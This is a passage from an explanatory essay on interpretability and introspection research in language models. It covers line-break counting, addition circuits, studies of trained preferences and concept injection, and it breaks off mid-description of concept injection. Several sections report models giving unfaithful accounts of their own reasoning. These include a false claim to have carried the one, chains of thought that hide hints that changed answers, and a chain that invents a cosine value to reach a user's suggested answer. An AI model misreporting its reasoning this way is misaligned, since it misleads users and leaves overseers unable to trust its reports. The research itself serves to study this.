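When a model answers without writing out any steps, all of its reasoning happens in its activations. Researchers have traced two such computations in unusual detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. One determines where to end a line of text, and the other adds 36 and 59. Both involve quantities, which a network could represent as symbols or in an analog format. The researchers also asked the model how it had reached its answer to the sum.

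### Finding the end of a line

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have a maximum line width. A model that predicts their text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. A person can see how close a line is to the margin, but the model receives only tokens, which vary in length and aren't labeled with their character counts.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including a space and a full stop. Adding it would bring the line to 52 characters, so the line should end before it. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150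 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

A linear probe, like the one that read latitudes out of Llama 2, recovered the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each of the 150 possible counts, the averages lay along a curve that twists through six dimensions, a little like a spiral staircase. The probe's high score therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

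The curve represents 150 counts in only six dimensions while keeping neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be so close together that noise blurred them, or the high counts would need enormous vectors, which cause trouble in a network that keeps rescaling its vectors. Giving every count its own dimension would also keep them apart, but it would take 150 dimensions.

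The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the limit. A simplified version with a circle shows how. Suppose the model places each count at an angle of two degrees per character, so that 42 characters is at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 is at 100 degrees. An attention head, the part of a layer that determines which earlier positions the model draws on, scores two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. If both vectors have length 1, this gives

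score = cos(angle between them)

If the head first turns the count by 16 degrees, 42 lines up exactly with 50, and the score reaches its maximum of 1. A count of 20 would be 44 degrees away and score only 0.72. The same turn also lines up 92 with 100, so the head can detect that eight characters remain whatever the line width. If the counts were represented as plain numbers instead of angles, the score would be 42 × 50 = 2,100. That product grows as the line of text gets longer and doesn't peak when eight characters remain.

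Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this with the real curve. Each head rotates the curve by a different amount. One head alone would respond much the same to 5 remaining characters as to 17, but the combined output of several heads distinguishes the two counts. Later in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

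The researchers also tested whether the model uses the count. In the activations for the 42-character line, they replaced the part that carried the count with the average for another count. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether the model ended the line. Erasing those dimensions seriously hurt the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. The work on places in Llama 2 lacked this kind of test.

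Heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjusting for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. After the second layer, probes for the count are still typically off by about five characters, but later layers make it more accurate.

The researchers used what they had learned about these heads to disrupt them. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters @@ mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the lines, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the next break properly. They tried 180 other pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive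 pairs generally came from code as well.

All of this comes from one model with private parameters. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compares open-weight models on the same task and reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

### Whether the count is analog

The count seems to be analog, since the activations move steadily along the curve as the line gets longer. The model then compares the count with the limit by turning one curve until it matches the other, which is more like lining up two dials than applying a rule to symbols. Precision declines as the count grows, as it does when people and animals judge quantities without counting.

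One objection is that the same activations can also be described as symbols. Gurnee and colleagues found ten "features", patterns that a separate analysis picks out of the activations, each of which responds to a range of counts. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. These could be ten symbols with meanings like "short" and "fairly long", and the researchers accept both descriptions as accurate. But if the features were simply on or off, they would show only roughly where in the line a word falls. The researchers could reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts quite closely from how strongly two or three neighbouring features respond. The strength of the responses therefore carries information that the labels alone would lose, which favours the analog description.

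Another objection to calling the curve analog is that it ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have somewhat similar ones again. A voltage that tracked the count would never move back towards its starting value as the count rose, but the minute hand of a clock is closer to its starting position at 55 minutes than at 30. If a clock with hands is analog, a curve that bends back towards itself can be too.

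The model only handles whole numbers of characters, so one could also argue that it holds a list of 150 separate codes that happen to lie in order. Researchers might settle this by averaging the activations for 40 and 50 characters and putting the result into the model. If the model uses position along the curve, it should act as if the line had about 45 characters. Averaging two unrelated codes would instead give a mixture of 40 and 50, with nothing to suggest 45.

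Even if the count is analog, it isn't a picture of the line, because no part of it stands for a particular word or for the space at the end. It is more like the voltage that tracked the gap between the cup and the plate.

### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, rather than recalling the answer from a memorised table or using the method children learn at school. One path estimates the size of the sum while the other finds its last digit.

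On the rough path, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the precise path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer by itself, but if the rough path narrows the sum to, say, the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

The researchers checked this by suppressing features in each path. When they suppressed the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had a rough estimate of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the approximate values of the two inputs, the last-digit path worked as before.

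The feature that combines 6 and 9 also works in texts that don't look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36, the same feature helps it reach 1995. The researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the model predicted 1998 instead, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

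Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. The experiments with suppressed features make the two paths credible, but the researchers may have missed others.

### Adding with angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark approached addition from a different direction, by first asking how models represent numbers. They found that the activations for a number combine its overall size with its position on several circles. On one circle a full turn takes 2 numbers, and on the others it takes 5, 10 or 100. A number n sits on a circle with period T at an angle of

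360° × n / T

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The table works this out for 36 and 59, ignoring full turns.

| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus some hundreds |

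A network can't add angles just by adding vectors, but it can use the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching rule for sines. Researchers had already found this method in tiny networks trained only to add numbers and give the remainder after division. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such network that uses five circles at once. A wrong answer may look good on one circle, but only the right answer scores highly on all five.

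Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, compared with 180 degrees on the circle of 2, so a small error on the larger circle can turn 95 into 94 or 96. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, suggests that the small circles make up for the imprecision of the large ones, though it treats this as an open question.

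The two accounts have much in common. The circle of 10 contains what Anthropic's precise path computes, and the overall size and the circle of 100 could supply the rough estimate. But the accounts don't match completely, because some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which doesn't fit a repeating pattern. The studies also examined different models, so the mismatch may reflect real differences between them.

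### The ring of months that the model doesn't use

To find the month six months after August, a person might picture the year as a circle and look at the opposite side. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model from 2024, the activations for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, so the model could find the answer by moving halfway around it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model instead turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February when asked for the month six months after August. The addition happens in layer 18, at the last token of the question. They could not find a ring for the answer there, and one appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

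To confirm this, they took the part of the layer-18 activations that held the answer to a question about months and pasted it into an ordinary sum. In over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, the model then gave the number they had predicted, such as 14 for six months after August. It never gave a month. A ring of twelve could not have produced 14, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it. Pasting also worked for many questions that the model had answered wrongly. For example, the model gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, but the pasted activations often led to 30, the correct sum, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert 30 into June.

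The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in that part of layer 18, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups that each handle one circle, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles only on plain sums, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the activations also carry the sum.

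Llama 3.1 8B has a ring of months that is easy to find and well suited to the question, but it adds without using the ring. Someone who had found only the ring could easily have concluded that the model imagines a calendar. The maps and colour layouts found in other models could mislead in the same way.

### What format the sums are in

The rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably analog. Its features respond to sums in a certain range, and damage to the precise path produces near misses instead of random numbers. The circles are harder to classify. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* contrasts rotation on a circle with sliding numbers along a line, as on a slide rule. Slide rules and dials are both standard examples of analog devices, and some slide rules are round, so an angle that grows with a number seems just as analog as a length that does.

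There are two good reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the numbers 5, 15 and 95 share a position on the circle of 10, so the angle doesn't track how large a number is. At most, it is an analog representation of the last digit. Second, a number's last digit depends on how people write it. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit a system that learned numbers from decimal numerals, and they give the network something closer to a code for numerals than a sense of quantity.

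The feature for 6 and 9 looks even more like a symbol. It works like one entry in an addition table and gives the same result in a sum as in a citation, so it has some of the independence of role and content that a language of thought requires. But a table entry isn't a proposition, and the experiments don't show that the model combines such entries by logical rules.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add by combining an analog estimate with something more like symbol lookup. Neither part is a picture, and the debate over pictures and propositions never produced a good name for the mixture.

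### Carrying the one

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation again for this version of the question and found the same features as before, none of them for carrying.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the explanation leaves out that the model got the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum.

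Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Suppose its training text includes "36 + 59 = 95". Training adjusts the parameters to make "95" more likely after the equals sign, and any internal method that achieves this will do. Elsewhere in the text, a teacher explains how to carry the 1. Training then makes the teacher's words more likely in that setting. The total error that training reduces is roughly

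L = L_sums + L_explanations + …

where each term measures how badly the model predicts one kind of text. No term compares the explanations with the model's activations. A model can therefore become very good at both tasks while its explanations describe how somebody else adds.

The model may still have had access to this information, because a transformer writing an explanation can draw on the vectors it computed at earlier positions, including those from when it worked out the sum. Training on text does little to encourage this. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request to show that an answer is right, and carrying the 1 does show that 36 and 59 make 95. But the model used the first person and the past tense to describe what it had done, and that description was false.

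The model's explanation could have been true if the model had written it before the answer. It could then have used the written steps, that 6 and 9 make 15 and that it should carry the 1, to work out the rest, though it would still have needed its hidden methods for each small step. A chain of thought is therefore a more promising kind of self-report than an explanation given afterwards. Ericsson and Simon similarly thought that people report better while they work.

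### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is accurate by giving a model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether the chain mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a cue favouring one option to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the user said which answer they thought was right. In another, the correct option in every worked example was (A).

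When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer. Only one mentioned the hint, and the others gave reasons that sounded relevant. For example, one question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a hint, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples favoured "implausible", it explained that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf.

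Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or the answer itself hidden in the technical data attached to the question. They looked at cases in which the model gave one answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, and measured

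rate = chains that admit using the hint / answers that the hint changed

with a correction for answers that would have changed anyway. The average rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. That is far better than one in 426, but both models still usually left out something that had changed their answer. They had plenty of room to mention it, since the chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that admitted it.

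Chen and colleagues also trained a model further by rewarding correct answers. It admitted using the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint over 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they admitted it in fewer than 2 percent of their chains of thought. This fits the explanation for the mistaken account of addition, because the reward depended on the answer and so did not encourage the models to describe how they had found it.

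A chain of thought can misreport a calculation as well as omit a hint, as Anthropic found when it traced Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, and the user said they had got 4. In its chain, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the activations showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested, and the trace showed that it had computed the root.

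The contrast between the two problems suggests that chains are more reliable when the model needs the written steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in 2025 with hints that took several steps of calculation to decode. The models nearly always did the decoding in their chains. A model can follow a hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" without writing anything down, so its chain can easily omit the hint. The low rates that Chen and colleagues found therefore apply mainly to simple influences like this, and to models from early 2025.

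### Whether people do any better

People misreport their reasons too. None of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment mentioned the position of the stockings, so by this measure they did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If we don't take this as proof that shoppers can't reason, we shouldn't take a model's false claim to have carried the 1 as proof that it can't.

That much is right, since an inaccurate report doesn't show that there was no reasoning. The model did reason when it added 36 and 59, and its reasoning worked well. But the reply doesn't make the model's reports more trustworthy. It gives us a reason to doubt people's explanations too, as Nisbett and Wilson wanted.

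The comparison with the shoppers is also generous to the models. A shopper probably doesn't notice that an item's position affects their choice, whereas a sentence naming the answer is part of the question. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who took an exam with some of the answers leaked and were then asked how they had solved it. Many might not mention the leak. We would usually suppose that they knew about it and call their silence concealment, but we can't assume either that a model knew or that it didn't.

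People can report how they do mental arithmetic more accurately than Claude 3.5 Haiku did. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Siegler asked young children how they had solved each of a series of addition problems. They described several methods, including remembering the answer and counting up from the larger number. When he pooled all the problems, their solution times suggested that they always counted up. But when he sorted the problems by reported method, the times fitted counting up very well on the problems where the children said they had used it, and much less well on the rest.

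Researchers could give a model a version of the same test. They would need some sums that it recalls directly, perhaps 2 + 2, and others that it works out by combining an estimate with a last digit. They could then ask how it solved each one and check whether its explanations varied with its activations. If it described the school method for every sum with a 1 to carry, regardless of how it had found the answer, its explanations would depend only on the problem.

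## Reporting preferences put in by training

Anthropic's researchers knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku had given a mistaken account of its addition only because they had traced the addition through its activations. Another way to know the right answer is to train the process into the model. Researchers choose a way of making decisions and train a model on examples of decisions made that way, without describing the method in the training text. They then ask the model how it decides. If it answers correctly, it can't be repeating a description it has read.

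### A hundred shoppers with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this design with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They gave random tastes to 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two things of one kind. Macbeth chooses flats, for instance, and Thor chooses refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, which for a flat might include natural light and quiet surroundings. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

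score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that watts and decibels are comparable.

In one problem, the fictional spy Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The values for A and B in the table come from the experiment. The other columns use made-up weights and ranges to show how weights determine a choice.

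| Attribute | A | B | B minus A, as a share of the range | Weight | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | +0.5 | −40 | −20 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | −0.2 | −60 | +12 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | −0.5 | −90 | +45 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | −0.2 | +10 | −2 |

The effects add up to +25, so this Bourne buys B. He wants a quiet vacuum cleaner, as most people would, but he also dislikes strong suction and long hoses, which nobody would guess from what people usually want.

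Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of new examples. There were 50 examples for each character, each giving only the two options and the character's choice. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models pairs of options again, but asked how heavily the models had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told the models not to give a decision. The models therefore had no record of their own choices to infer the weights from.

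### How accurate the reports were

The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers chose and weights the model used | .84 | .87 |
| Weights used and reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights used and reports after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
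| Weights used and reports after further training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| The model's existing preferences, before training in self-report | .46 | .40 |
| The model's existing preferences, after training in self-report | .71 | .70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, so common sense can't explain the correlations of .54 and .50. Both are still moderate, though. If the reported and actual weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of .54 would mean that the model correctly reported whether it preferred more or less of an attribute about two-thirds of the time.

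To train the models in self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Accuracy rose to about the level of the best result they cite for people, a correlation of about .80. Part of this gain might have come from learning that the right answers need not be sensible. For example, a model that has read many property listings praising natural light may be less likely to report that Macbeth dislikes it.

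The test on existing preferences helps rule this out as the whole explanation. The researchers asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and again compared the weights behind the choices with the weights the models reported. Nobody had trained these preferences into the models, and many of them were presumably sensible, so learning to give odd answers should have made the reports less accurate, but they became much more accurate. However, this test lacks the main advantage of random weights, because another model could probably guess a good deal about what Valjean would want. The researchers did not test how well it would do.

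### Habits that models describe without being taught to

Plunkett and colleagues built on an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to show broad habits. Some learned from examples to make risky choices and others to make cautious ones. When asked, the models described these tendencies with significant accuracy, although the training examples never described them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) recounts another case, in which models trained to write code with security flaws made statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

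Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models' original training text may already have linked unsafe code with people's statements about writing it. Training a model to write such code would then also make it more likely to say that it does so. This objection is much weaker against the random weights, since it is hard to imagine text that links Bourne with a dislike of long hoses.

Later work suggests that very little has to change inside a model to produce this kind of self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single "rank-1 adapter" is enough. If part of a network normally turns a vector x into Wx, a rank-1 adapter changes the result to

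Wx + b(a · x)

where a and b are two learned vectors. The adapter measures how far x points along a, and adds that much of b. Everything the model has learned about its new habit therefore has to pass through one direction, b. The same paper found that the researchers could reproduce the full effect by adding a single fixed vector to the activations, known as a steering vector.

Suppose this vector stands for something like "risky". It could push the model towards risky bets and, separately, towards the word "bold" when someone asks for a self-description. The bets and the self-description would agree because the vector causes both, without the model having observed any of its choices. This account fits a finding cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) that self-descriptions get worse when a model has learned to show the habit only in response to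 a particular trigger. However, a vector that pushes the same way on every text could hardly account for 500 unrelated weights, so Plunkett and colleagues' models must have learned something more detailed.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately lenient definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

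Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two reports from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They don't count this description as introspection, because the model can't read aloud and was most likely imitating how people talk about writing.

The second report concerned the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. If the network gives a token the score s, the sampling rule picks that token with a probability proportional to

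e^(s/T)

where T is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1 would have probabilities of 94 and 6 percent at 0.5, and 67 and 33 percent at 2. The rule applies after the last layer, so the network never receives T. It can only look for signs of T in the text so far, such as odd wording. At a low temperature, Gemini described its answers as consistent and correctly judged its temperature to be low. Comșa and Shanahan count this kind of report as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the report.

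Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have said the same. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore define introspection as requiring privileged access, which means it must give information about an internal state more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

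In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google were asked to write a factual, crazy or neutral sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same sentence and told what kind had been requested.

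This is a good argument against the undemanding definition, but the experiment is a poor test of whether models can introspect. The network has no direct way of detecting its temperature setting, so privileged access to it would have been surprising. The models' judgements were also no better than chance in the comparison with other models, so they would have failed Comșa and Shanahan's requirement of accuracy too.

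### Predicting one's own answers

A year earlier, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had tested whether models have privileged access to something they do compute, the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct reply to "What would be the second character of your response?" is "u". The model had to reply without a chain of thought.

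Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour at first, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of it. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained everything there was to learn, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. But on new kinds of prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted it 36.6 percent of the time. Each model was better at predicting itself than the other model was, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

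In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. On prompts where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This suggests that the predictions were based at least partly on how it would now answer, rather than on stored facts about its earlier answers.

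Binder and colleagues propose that the models simulate themselves, first computing their answer internally and then extracting the property they need. This is like going from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year, except that the first step produces what the model would have said. It would also explain the failures. Models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, perhaps because a whole story is too long to compute before the first word of the reply. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting when Llama would give in to a user's hint or doubt. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

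Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over other models in predicting its own answers, but it reveals nothing about how the model reaches them. Song, Lederman and colleagues accept the result as evidence of privileged access, though their own definition of privileged access makes this debatable. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, an outsider who wants to know what a model would say can run it on the prompt, which would usually be at least as reliable and take little or no extra computation.

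### Asking models about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu had another doubt about this test. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which one is predicting itself, so GPT-4o may just be badly suited to learning how Llama behaves. A better comparison would use nearly identical models.

They tested 21 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly, from how probable it found each sentence:

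direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model answers from its own knowledge, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-identical model.

Most models did well by both methods, but their replies were only weakly related to their direct preferences, with correlations never above .25. After accounting for how similar two models were, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than they matched the other model's. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result.

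Some of the near-identical models came from the OLMo 2 family and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Comparing them is the fairest test in that respect, but also the least informative, because their preferences are so similar that a model whose reports drew on its own preferences would match the other model's almost as well. Comparisons between less similar models could have revealed a larger advantage for models reporting their own preferences, but they showed none.

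*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that the conclusion rests on a null result. The study also did not train the models to report on themselves, whereas Binder and colleagues' models did well only after training. The two results are compatible, since models may gain little from privileged access until training rewards them for using it.

### Using confidence without reporting it

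Models may also know something about themselves that they don't put into words. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models for metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states. Both kinds of test came from research on animals, which can act on their thoughts but can't describe them.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can tell when it is unsure should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had tested the models on the same questions beforehand, and he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. Many models' decisions still correlated with whether they had answered correctly, but never above .3. For models whose token probabilities were available, he could instead measure how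 evenly they had spread probability over the possible answers. This predicted their decisions better, with a correlation of nearly .5 for the best model.

The models often relied on misleading cues. Several passed on factual questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, although they were better than average at the numerical ones. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

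In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before. Ackerman tells it, sometimes falsely, that its earlier answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one, but doesn't say what that answer was. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, he also ran a version in which the earlier answer had merely been "lost in transmission". He scored success as

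(change rate when told it was wrong − change rate when lost) / (1 − change rate when lost)

A model that changed 20 percent of its answers when they were lost and 60 percent when they were wrong would score 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The best models got about halfway to a perfect score. Ackerman could not explain the results of three of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, by random choices, deliberately implausible answers or added noise on either set of questions. They may have been simulating themselves, as Binder and colleagues proposed, but without special training.

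The games avoid one weakness of self-reports, because a model can't succeed by sounding like a thoughtful person. They don't show what the signal of confidence is. Ackerman did not look inside the models, so he could not check whether changing such a signal would change their decisions.

### Where the reported weights come from

Because Bourne's preference weights were random and the conversations were separate, GPT-4o could not have inferred his tastes from common sense or from its past choices. It could still have been right without observing how it chooses. Training may have changed both its choices for Bourne and its reports about him, leaving it with something like a note that Bourne dislikes long hoses. People have this kind of self-knowledge too. Someone who says they never take sugar in tea is usually right, and they can know this without watching themselves refuse it.

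Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible and don't claim that their models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same point about their results. When Plunkett's team asked for the reports, they told the models not to output a decision, which makes a stored note more plausible. A model may still have compared the two vacuum systems internally, but it may also have gone straight to reporting the weights, in which case it had no decision to observe.

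The results on existing preferences don't rule out such notes, since a belief about what Valjean is like could shape both the choice of cereal and the report. Binder and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain this way, because a model is unlikely to have a note about the second character of every answer it might give. But that experiment concerned what a model would say, not the weights that explain why it would say it.

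The reports may not count as privileged access either. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character. An outsider could instead ask the model to make ten choices and, for each attribute, add up how far the chosen options exceeded the rejected ones. If the choices followed the weights without error, these totals would correlate with the weights at about .75, by a rough calculation. Errors would lower that figure, but .75 is well above the .54 GPT-4o scored before training in self-report and about equal to its score afterward.

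A decisive test would change how the model decides without changing any stored note. Researchers could edit an open-weight model's activations during a decision so that hose length counted for more, then see whether the reported weight rose. If the report came from a stored note, it should stay the same. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a related criterion, that deciding and reporting should share part of their computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a causal link more directly, by placing a concept in a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices.

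### What a reported weight says about format

A report that hose reach has a weight of −90 is a proposition only because Plunkett and colleagues asked for labelled numbers. The model could write the same answer whether it held the preference as a symbol or as an analog quantity, such as a position along one direction in its activations.

The accuracy of the reports also does little to show whether the models contain graded quantities, because a list of likes and dislikes could be enough to produce it. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that stored only the sign of each weight, and always reported 100 or −100, would achieve a correlation of about .87, which is higher than either model's score.

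The choices are no more informative about format. Plunkett and colleagues calculated the weights by assuming that the models add up weighted attributes, but a model could make nearly the same choices by following rules, such as avoiding the longer hose unless the other machine is much louder. Because of Anderson's mimicry problem, training on choices can give a model known preferences but not a known format.

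Researchers would have to start from a computation they have already traced to test whether a model can report the format it reasons in. For example, they could ask Llama 3.1 8B how it does calculations with months and see whether it describes adding numbers or moving around a ring. The reports would be convincing only if they changed when the model's method did, as in Siegler's study of children.

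## Noticing a concept placed in the activations

GPT-4o could have reported Jason Bourne's tastes from a stored description, because nobody changed its decision process while it was running. In experiments first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a concept to a model's activations while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything. A stored description can't explain a correct answer, since nothing in the model's training or the conversation reveals which concept he will add.

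### How to inject a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the method concept injection. For the concept of bread, it works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer, at the last token before its reply.
2. Record the same activations for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a vector for whatever sets bread apart.
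3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. Add the bread vector at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

The addition is

h_new = h + αv

where h is the model's activation, v is the bread vector and α sets the strength.

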